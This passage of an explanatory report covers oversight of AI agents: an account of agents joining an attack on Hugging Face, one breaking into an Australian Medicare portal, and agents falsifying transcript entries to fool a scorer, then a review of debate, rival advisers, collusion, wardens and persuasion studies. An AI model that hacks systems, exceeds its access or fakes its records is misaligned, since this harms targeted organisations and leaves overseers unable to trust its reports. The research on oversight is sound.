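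The agents also acted much faster than any governing board or legislature could. On July 11, hundreds of them dropped other projects to join the attack within hours of learning that it was possible. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board took part. OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until July 20, a week after it ended. An audit weeks later can help prevent the next attack, but someone also has to be able to stop an attack in progress.

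About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained false entries, which showed an agent running one command when the computer had run another. All the falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests, although it can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. The entries were meant to deceive the automatic scorer, and METR found no sign that the agents took human readers into account. But a human auditor would have relied on the same transcripts.

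The agents wrote out their reasoning before they acted and made little effort to disguise it. Some discussed plans to falsify the transcript in that same transcript. METR isn't sure why they expected nobody to check it. This reasoning may currently be the most candid record of what agents are doing, but an overseer can't count on it staying candid, particularly if future agents learn that people read it.

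One remedy is to compare records from different systems. METR took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity. Hugging Face's logs could provide a stronger check because they came from outside OpenAI.

To get through the material in six days, METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages, made up differences between two sets of data, and overlooked a large amount of data for one chart. METR's staff checked what they could, but say they had to defer substantially to the agents.

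The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and the second agent suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

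METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying about the transcripts, but is not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied. METR could have used a model from another company, which would at least not have been judging copies of itself. It still thinks AI assistance was worthwhile, because it could not have done an investigation like this in the time available without it.

### Eighty-three days before anyone told Australia

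In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs who learned of this and when.

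The breach happened early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security staff had documented it by August 12, after the Hugging Face attack led the company to review billions of earlier runs. OpenAI waited another 29 days, until September 10, to notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It emailed an address the agency uses for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 in the morning, and nobody noticed it until the next afternoon.

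The email called the problem a "security vulnerability." Services Australia's staff did not confirm it until September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. The government was responsible for this part of the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on September 23 and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

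OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing on October 6. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, but now thought it better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that the country was relying on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what was happening.

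The Australian government does not direct OpenAI and so is not its principal, but it depended on OpenAI to report OpenAI's own failure, as a principal with no independent channel would. Hugging Face did not have to rely on OpenAI because it detected the attack itself.

Most of the detail about the government's response comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released in November after a senator asked for them. Parliament can ask ministers for such papers, but Australians still depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of what happened inside the company between June and September.

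By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was using about 7,000 specialized chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to run AI models that searched about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. Few audit offices could afford to repeat that search. GAO's entire annual budget would cover about four and a half years of it.

### The channels now being built

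After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wanted independent researchers to run or at least review those investigations, The Decoder reports. The newer proposals try to have outsiders in place before something goes wrong.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators who are there all year could learn how the systems work, choose questions as they arise, and see alerts the day they come in. They would not have to wait for the company to decide that an incident deserved investigation.

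These evaluators would probably do best on access and expertise. They would probably do worse on appointment, since a company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave, and on publication, unless they can report a serious problem without the company's approval. They could check more effectively if the security logs were copied automatically to a system that neither the agents nor the company's managers could edit. After months in the same office, they may also come to share the company's point of view.

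Legislators can make audits compulsory, as Illinois has done for AI developers with SB 315. But Gujarat's compulsory audits were unreliable, and AI audits could become just as unreliable unless someone other than the developer chooses the auditor and controls its pay. The auditor also needs a right to see the raw logs and, preferably, records from outside the company.

The 2025 text of a California bill, AB 1405, provides for a public registry of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This could help buyers avoid bad auditors, although similar rules did not stop the false readings in Gujarat. A registry would help more if the state also repeated a random sample of each auditor's tests.

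Another California bill, SB 813, would have private organizations certify AI developers under state supervision. The 2025 version gave certified developers some legal protection if their AI caused harm. A private certifier can hire specialists whom a government agency can't afford. But if developers can choose their certifier, certifiers have a reason to be lenient, and a certificate granted too easily would also make it harder for victims to sue.

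On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. If the committee hires the auditor and receives the findings directly, management loses some of its control over the audit, as it did in accounting under Sarbanes-Oxley. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could drop its auditor after an unwelcome report. The committee would also be a weak check if its members relied on management to explain the findings.

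Australia is considering requiring companies to report security incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. With a duty to report promptly, OpenAI would have sent its email about Medicare in August instead of September, but not as early as June, because in June it had not yet noticed what its agent had done.

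## How would rival AI advisers brief a human principal?

An auditor who uses one AI system to read an organization's records has to trust that system, as METR did when it reviewed the Hugging Face attack. Several researchers have proposed giving the principal two or more AI advisers with reasons to correct one another. The proposals differ in who sees the records, who speaks to the principal, and what the advisers gain.

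Suppose a retailer has handed its purchasing to AI agents, which request bids, choose suppliers and log their reasons. They placed about a million orders last year, and a packaging company called Northgate won an unusually large share of them. The board wants to know whether the purchasing division favors Northgate or Northgate made the best offers. The directors can't read a million orders, and the division reports that it found nothing wrong.

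### Debate before a judge

The best-known design is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements to a human judge. The judge picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information.

In the Northgate case, both debaters would read all the division's records and speak to the board, which would act as judge. Each would earn its reward only by winning. Neither would have to defend an assigned side, so if the records plainly showed favoritism, both could say so and compete to explain it better.

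The design depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting, but they give a reason to expect it when a large question breaks down into small ones. Suppose that, out of a million orders in a year, Northgate won 12,000 despite a lower qualified bid, and one debater claims the number is only 3,000. Its opponent asks it to split the figure, and it answers 1,000 for the first half of the year's orders and 2,000 for the second. At least one of these must be too low, so the opponent points to that half and the first debater has to split it again. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single order, and a director can look up the bids. The board can expose the false total by checking only the addition and that one order.

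Their main theoretical result generalizes this. A judge with limited time who works alone can answer only questions that are quick to solve. With one adviser, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, like a completed sudoku. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. One example is finding the best move in a board game with a limit on turns. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge reliably gets the last small question right. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

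They meant debate mainly as a way to train AI. A system that has learned that lying loses debates should also answer honestly when nobody is there to contradict it, so the board could ask it directly about Northgate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the proposal as a way to safely receive advice from highly capable AI, which is closer to what the board needs. A board that holds the debate live can also see where its advisers disagree.

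Favoritism is hard to judge in this game because it may be a pattern that no single order proves. Each choice of Northgate could be defensible, and only the total would look odd. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarize the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works well when the parts add up, as in a count of orders, but they are unsure whether it works for other kinds of evidence.

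Judges may also keep their prior beliefs, so a board that is proud of its purchasing system might be hard to persuade. A losing debater may risk a misleading argument, since a narrow defeat is no better for it than a heavy one. The judge could reduce this incentive by awarding points instead of just naming a winner. The debaters also need to be about equally capable, or the stronger one could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Two copies of one model would be evenly matched, but they would also tend to make the same mistakes.

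### Arguments too tangled to refute

Often the opponent can't tell which part of an argument is false, as it could in the count of orders. Suppose a debater justifies Northgate's share with 200 estimates of delays, defects and future prices, and its conclusion holds only if all 200 are right. Both debaters suspect that one is wrong, but finding it would take more computing power than either has. The opponent has to pick one estimate to attack, and it will probably pick a sound one, so the bad argument survives. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it has come up in experiments as well as in theory.

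*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one solution, a version of debate that the honest side can win with limited computing power. But the debater making the case has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which here would mean documenting all 200 estimates. This removes much of debate's appeal, because the two sides no longer go straight to the point in dispute.

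*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but gives the two systems different jobs. The *prover* chooses an answer and breaks the case for it into smaller claims. The *estimator* only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that the judge can check. Both systems can read the purchasing records, but the prover makes the case to the board. The estimator wins if neither system can find a flaw in its probabilities.

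The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the bad estimate. If it expects about one error in 200, it can give each estimate a 99.5 percent chance of being right. If the estimates are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is only about 37 percent, too low to support the conclusion. The prover can defend its argument only by showing that a specific probability is wrong, and it doesn't know where the error is either.

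The same doubts would also undermine an honest argument that needed all 200 estimates to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise success only to an honest prover that can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A random sample of 200 orders could provide such an argument. If Northgate had made the best offer in nearly all of them, one or two mistakes wouldn't change the conclusion.

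An honest prover can beat any estimator if it has a stable argument built from parts it can solve. An honest estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can beat a dishonest prover on average, even if the argument is unstable. So the game rejects some true answers to keep out false ones. If the prover can't find a stable argument either way, the board doesn't find out about Northgate, but nobody has misled it. The theory is still changing. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects the error.

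### Advisers that care what the board decides

A debater gains only by winning, but a commercial adviser's incentives may depend more on what the board does, because the company that built it might own shares in Northgate or in a competitor. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when a user with several such advisers can do as well as she would with a single adviser whose goals exactly matched hers.

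Their answer depends on a condition called *market alignment*. Give each adviser a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the weighted average of what each decision is worth to the advisers. The condition holds if this average matches what the decision is worth to the user, apart from a constant and a small error. In symbols, for every decision *a* and every state of the world *y*,

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε,

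where Uᵢ is the value to adviser *i*, wᵢ is its weight, u is the value to the user, c is the constant, and ε is the largest error allowed. No single adviser has to be close to the user, and nobody has to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. In a version with made-up numbers, a patient needs either drug X or drug Y. The right drug is worth 0.6 to the patient and the wrong one 0.4. Both advisers care about the patient, but one also gains 0.3 if the doctor prescribes X, and the other gains 0.3 if she prescribes Y.

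| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Patient | X's adviser | Y's adviser | Advisers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| X | Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Y | X | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Y | Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Each adviser prefers its sponsor's drug whatever the patient needs. But exactly one of them always gets the extra 0.3, so their average payoff is the patient's benefit plus a constant 0.15, and the condition holds without error.

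To see why this helps, suppose half the patients need Y, and the doctor knows so little that she prescribes X to everyone. If Y's adviser told her what each patient needed, its own average payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. X's adviser would average 0.75 instead of 0.8, but it couldn't stop her from listening to Y's adviser. More generally, better advice that helps the patient also raises the advisers' average payoff, so at least one of them gains by giving it.

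Now suppose both advisers gain 0.3 if the doctor prescribes X. Any weighted average of their payoffs is then the patient's benefit plus 0.3 for X, and the patient's benefit alone for Y. No constant can cancel a bonus that depends on the decision, and even the best constant leaves an error of 0.15. Under the theorems, the user can lose up to twice the error, or 0.3. Prescribing the wrong drug reduces the patient's benefit by only 0.2, so the theorems guarantee nothing here. Neither adviser has any reason to reveal that a patient needs Y.

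If every available adviser came from a company that profits when Northgate does well, the board would be in the same position, and hiring ten advisers would be no better than hiring two.

### Three guarantees and what they assume

In the Northgate case, the advisers would all see the same records and each talk to the board privately. Collina and colleagues prove three main results about this kind of conversation. Each result holds in every equilibrium, meaning any situation where no adviser can gain by changing only its own behavior.

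Theorem 1 covers a board that talks to all the advisers and makes the best use of what it hears. It assumes that a perfectly aligned adviser, one that shared the board's goals exactly, could lead the board to the best decision that everyone's information allows. Under this assumption, the board does at most 2ε worse with the rivals than it would with the aligned adviser.

Theorem 5 relaxes this assumption. An aligned adviser only has to give the board a good estimate of what each decision is worth. In exchange, the board has to report its current estimates honestly in every round, then choose better-looking options with higher probability instead of always taking the one that looks best. The theorem also assumes that the board's information and the advisers' are *substitutes*, meaning that having one makes the other less useful. The board gets close to the best possible result if the conversation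 is long enough.

With two options, the proof guarantees estimates within 0.1 of the truth 95 percent of the time only after about 120 trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations might settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Under Theorem 6, the board tries out all the advisers and then works only with the one that serves it best, though the others still care what the board decides. The board does at most 2ε worse than it would with an aligned adviser, with no extra assumptions about anyone's information. If the chosen adviser served the board worse than that, any rival could replace it by acting as an aligned adviser would, and at least one rival would prefer the result.

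Theorem 6 is probably the most practical of the three, since companies already test products before signing a contract. But the board has to recognize good advice during the trial, and it wants advisers because it can't judge the division itself. So it would need test cases with known answers, such as past orders that human auditors already investigated.

All three theorems assume that each adviser fixes its rule for answering in advance, and that the board knows these rules and draws the right conclusions from them. This is reasonable for an AI model whose training is finished, but less so if the adviser remembers earlier conversations and adapts. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylized and point out that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games, so real advisers may not reach one.

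The advisers also have to take account of one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a courtroom example whose numbers also work for the board's decision. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that the division favors Northgate. The board gets 2 if it replaces Northgate when there is favoritism or keeps it when there isn't, and 1 otherwise. One adviser gains only if the board replaces Northgate, and the other only if the board keeps it.

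If each adviser plans as though the board will hear nobody else, the first says nothing useful, because an uninformed board would replace Northgate anyway. The second reports "no favoritism" whenever that is true and half the time when it is false. A "no favoritism" report is therefore right half the time, which is just enough for the board to keep Northgate. The board gets 5/3 on average, the same as if it replaced Northgate without advice. If the advisers responded to each other instead, then by Theorem 1 the board would get the full 2.

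It is hard to say how often market alignment holds in practice. One hopeful argument is that developers who all try to build a faithful adviser will err in different directions, so the average will be close to the target. By the paper's formula, with two decisions and two states of the world, about 1,000 advisers would give 95 percent confidence of an error of at most 0.05. But their errors would have to be independent, which is doubtful for models with similar training.

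Far fewer advisers may be enough in some cases. Collina and colleagues tested the idea on moral judgments and movie ratings, using 100 variations of a prompt as 100 advisers. The best weighted average of the advisers had a lower mean squared error than the best single adviser, by about 52 percent for the moral judgments and 71 percent for the movies. These results are encouraging, but the theorems mostly need the error to be small for every decision, and the average error could be low even if the error on the Northgate decision were large.

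### One misaligned adviser with no rival

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a user who has only one adviser, whose goals differ from hers. Suppose the board has to judge whether each of several Northgate contracts is fair. The board wants to judge as many correctly as possible, while the adviser wants it to call as many as possible fair. Each contract has a 40 percent chance of being fair, so without advice the board would call them all unfair and be right 60 percent of the time.

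The adviser's best plan is to report every fair contract as fair, along with two-thirds of the unfair ones. A report of "fair" is then right half the time, so the board might as well accept it. The adviser gets a verdict of "fair" on 80 percent of the contracts. The board is right 60 percent of the time, no more often than it would be without the adviser, even though the adviser knows which contracts are fair.

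This happens whenever the contracts are independent of one another. If they are related, the board can gain something. But Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the adviser does the best it can for itself, the board will be right at most 1.5 times as often as it would be without advice. In an example with six related facts, they find a ratio of about 1.26. These figures limit how much the board can gain and don't guarantee that it gains anything. A rival adviser that wanted verdicts of "unfair" would have a reason to expose the false reports.

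### Many systems that can't easily talk to each other

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler proposes dividing the work among many specialized systems. Some compete to propose plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from others that compete to find problems. Specialized agents carry out the chosen plan, while separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

At the retailer, the purchasing agents would only place orders. Monitoring systems would check the orders against the budget and the rules, and report to the board. Competing advisers would then tell the board what it could do about Northgate. Drexler doesn't specify the rewards, but he expects auditors and critics to have goals that conflict with those of the systems they check.

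AI advisers might collude against the people they advise, but Drexler argues that designers can make this difficult. Collusion is harder when it requires many systems and a single defector can ruin it. It is also harder when the systems have different histories and goals, can communicate only through a few channels, make each decision once instead of repeatedly, and know little about the wider situation. The board could therefore hire advisers from several developers, let them exchange only messages that it can read, and use a fresh copy with no memory for each briefing. Drexler argues from general principles and reports no experiments, so it is uncertain how well this would work against very capable systems.

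Some of these precautions conflict with the other designs. Debaters have to answer each other's statements, and Collina's advisers have to take account of their rivals. If the board didn't tell its advisers about one another, it might prevent a deal between them but get the worthless advice from the courtroom example. A reasonable compromise is to tell each adviser that it has rivals and what their goals are, but give them no private way to talk. Fresh copies also lack any information about the company that isn't in their files.

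### Controlling what each system can read

The report-writing system in Waites's *Artificial Organisations* (2026) restricts access to documents as well as the flow of messages. A Composer drafts the text, a Corroborator checks it against the sources, and a Critic with no access to the sources judges whether the text is clear and complete. The software gives the Critic no function for opening the sources, so it can't read them whatever its instructions are, unlike an employee who is told not to open a file but still can.

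The table shows how these roles would work for the board.

| System | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | The board's question, the purchasing records, and comments on earlier drafts | Writes the briefing |
| Corroborator | The briefing and the purchasing records | Checks that the records support each claim |
| Critic | The briefing and the board's question | Judges whether the briefing answers the question |

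The Critic works without the records because a reader who knows them may fill gaps in the briefing without noticing. It has to rely on the text alone, as a director would.

The board receives only a briefing that has passed both checks, so it hears one account. The process is closer to editing than to rivalry, because no system gains from what the board decides or from defeating another. The board could learn more by also asking for the rejected drafts and the Corroborator's objections.

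Waites ran the system on 474 small writing and research tasks. The Corroborator flagged 52 percent of the 733 documents it checked as containing at least one unsupported claim. In one task, the Composer had to write a literature review from little more than a list of search results. It invented themes at first, but by the fourth draft it refused to and offered alternatives.

It is hard to know how much the separation contributed, because Waites did not compare the system with one that lacked it. All the agents used models from the same family, Claude 4.5, and the system drafted the paper about itself under his direction. Waites takes the nearly even split between supported and unsupported documents as a sign that the Corroborator was working properly, but choosing between the two labels at random would also produce a nearly even split.

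### Records that the purchasing agents did not write

In a case Waites describes, such checking tested whether reports agreed with the documentation, not whether they were true. The Corroborator rejected six reports in a row about the system's own features because the documentation did not support them. Later reports passed after the documentation had improved, although the features had not changed.

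The other designs have the same gap. Suppose a competitor underbid Northgate on a large order, and a purchasing agent logged the bid as late when it had arrived on time. Two debaters can narrow their dispute to that one order, but both will find the same false entry. An estimator can distrust the log in general but has no specific reason to doubt this entry. Collina's theorems guarantee the board the best decision that the available information allows, but that information doesn't include when the bid actually arrived. Drexler's monitoring systems would also miss the false entry if they relied on the division's log.

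Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal can't be a lie, and that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. In their experiment, the debaters revealed pixels from a hidden image and could not fake them.

Evidence about Northgate exists outside the division. The losing bidder, for example, has its own copy of the bid and a record of when it was sent. Before a dispute begins, the board could have suppliers send a copy of every bid to an archive that the purchasing agents can't edit. An adviser with access to that archive could compare a million log entries with the original bids and show the directors the few that don't match. Without the archive, even an honest adviser could tell them little more than whether the division's records are consistent with one another.

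## Do rival AI advisers help people judge correctly?

Researchers test debate with questions whose answers they already know. They count how often judges choose correctly after hearing the advisers.

### How the experiments work

The judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, chooses between two answers, and each debater usually defends an assigned one. The debaters know the subject better than the judge or have read something the judge can't see. Researchers compare debate with leaving the judge to answer alone and with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question that system.

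In most of these experiments, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would do no better than chance. If debate beats consultancy, two opposed advisers have therefore helped the judge more than one unreliable adviser did. A neutral adviser that tried to be right would be much harder to beat, but the usual design does not include one.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate did better in later studies where debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, used human debaters. Judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful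 Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, used AI debaters. People were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tried AI judges on a wider range of questions in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy, but when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge to quote from, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

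### People judging debates about unfamiliar technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on subjects few of them knew well. They recruited about 690 English speakers online and kept 507 responses across five experiments. Each person judged only one question.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement is that the government banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided the aircraft were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement. The researchers asked about this general belief first and made sure roughly half of each group held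 the correct belief.

Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy experiment, people questioned a single copy of the model instead. Nobody was allowed to look anything up.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
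| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The rise in accuracy after debate was statistically significant (p = .028; chance alone would produce so large a change less than 3 percent of the time). Of the 23 people who changed their answer, 19 ended up with the right one. Consultancy led more people to change their answer, but it moved slightly more of them away from the right answer than toward it. It also raised people's confidence more than debate did.

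The evidence that debate improved people's answers is stronger than the evidence that it beats consultancy. The debate group started well below 50 percent, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, which could easily be chance in samples this small. Pay also differed, averaging about £17 an hour for debate and £11 for consultancy.

People who began with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20 to 44 percent correct. Those who began with the right belief went from 62 to 70 percent. Neither change is statistically significant on its own.

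Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58 percent of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues nevertheless take this as a sign that what people learn from a debate helps them answer related questions.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people hold much stronger opinions. Debate again beat consultancy, though people's gains were smaller.

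### What 57.6 percent would mean for a board

If the board that suspects its purchasing division of favoring Northgate used this method on 100 yes-or-no questions of similar difficulty, it would get about 42 wrong, compared with about 50 if it tossed a coin. With only 92 participants, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 47 to 68 percent, so the method might be no better than tossing a coin.

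A single verdict should therefore hardly change the directors' minds. If they thought there was a 20 percent chance of favoritism, a verdict of "favoritism" from a method that is right 57.6 percent of the time would raise it to about 25 percent. This assumes the method is equally accurate whether or not there is favoritism. The increase might justify examining more orders, but it would be a poor reason to drop a supplier.

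The same study suggests two ways to get more accurate judgments from a debate. One is to pay attention to how confident readers are in their answers. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61 percent chose correctly. The figure rose to 75 percent among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but this group made up only 28 percent of the pool.

The other is to combine votes. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three afterward, and the members never met. The groups' majority answers were right 43 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised the final figure to 65 percent. When other participants discussed the question in small groups, their accuracy did not improve (63 percent before, 62 percent after), but their confidence rose. Directors who use a debate should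 probably write down their answers before they talk to one another.

### AI models judging debates

A busy board might prefer to have another AI system judge the debate. Carro and colleagues tried eight models as judges, and the results for six are given here.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
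| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. The other two models, both small, also got worse, but not significantly.

Five of these six models were far more accurate than people both before and after the debate, although the study's title makes people look like the better judges. The models had probably learned the facts in training, so they had little to gain from the debate. Someone who wanted the right answers to these questions would have done better to ask GPT-5.2 directly than to judge a debate. Asking the model directly wouldn't work for questions about a company's private records, which the model wasn't trained on.

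To give the models something to learn, the researchers also told them to start from a true or a false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50 to 60 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve overall and tended to move further toward whichever belief it had been given. This is hard to interpret, because a model told to hold a false belief may just be following that instruction.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a simpler explanation for the mixed results. They found that debate helps an AI judge only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, however well they argue.

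Adding more AI judges did not help much either. Panels of seven copies of the same model were no more accurate than panels of three, and making three copies agree on an answer lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17 percent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 9 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 28 percent of the time. The instructions for the mixed panels also gave the judges different personalities, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference.

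### A second adviser that only gives warnings

In a debate, both advisers have to argue a full case. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler setup. One AI system talks to the person, and a second, the *warden*, reads the conversation and sends the person private notes when it suspects manipulation. The warden can't see the first system's private reasoning or block its messages, and the person still makes the decision.

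The experiment had 120 participants, who each worked through four scenarios: choosing which candidate to hire, which of three funds to invest in, whether to pitch a bold or a safe strategy to a board, and how many of their files to open to a coding assistant. In two of the four, picked at random, the AI adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund that paid the broker a high fee. In the other two, it only tried to help. Some participants had a warden in all four scenarios, and the rest had none. The adviser was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was an older, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

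In 65.4 percent of cases without a warden, people made the choice that the manipulative adviser was steering them toward. Some of them would probably have made it anyway, so this figure overstates the adviser's influence. With a warden, the figure fell to 30.4 percent. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board pitch. It was only 19 points for hiring, which could be due to chance.

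The warden also gave false alarms. When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring scenario, the warden flagged ordinary discussion of a candidate's weaknesses as an attempt to steer the decision. In the investment scenario, it warned people about honest advisers who recommended the fund with the best expected return. Some false alarms did little harm. For example, people warned about a legitimate request for a folder usually offered the specific file instead.

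How much these false alarms matter depends on how often advisers are manipulative. Suppose a principal talks to 100 AI advisers, 10 of them manipulative. On the study's figures, a warden would prevent about 3.5 manipulated decisions and spoil almost 8 good ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden helps only when more than about one adviser in five is manipulative. For decisions where manipulation could do serious damage, a warden would be worthwhile even if far fewer advisers were manipulative.

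The researchers also ran more than 16,000 conversations in which AI models took the person's place. Manipulative advisers succeeded 34.7 percent of the time without a warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with a strong one, so a warden can help even if it is less capable than the adviser. Advisers succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only send a fixed warning. But the simulated users generally followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so these results are better for comparing wardens than for predicting what people will do.

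Like a human devil's advocate, a warden can be useful without proposing an alternative. But it sees only the conversation, and its instructions are to look for appeals to guilt, false urgency, growing pressure and suspicious claims. It has little to object to when an adviser calmly presents accurate facts and leaves out inconvenient ones.

### AI against champion debaters

A major reason why AI is so persuasive seems to be the large amount of information it provides. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

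The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, they raised agreement by 8.3 points, while AI raised it by about 13.

Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching. They practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. After coaching, they still trailed it by about 4 points. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

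A board could therefore make its advisers less persuasive by limiting how much they write and how fast they reply. They would still be as persuasive as a very good human debater, and their advice would be no more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether they moved toward the truth.

Participants also heard only one side, much as in a consultancy, so the study doesn't show what happens when an equally persuasive AI system replies. In the debates about technology, where both sides used the same model, most people who changed their minds moved toward the truth.

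The warden experiment mostly used decisions with a clearly worse option, where bad advice is relatively easy to spot. A warden might do much worse in a setting like the persuasion study's, where the policy questions had no right answer and the AI was instructed to persuade by providing information.

### Correct verdicts and selected facts

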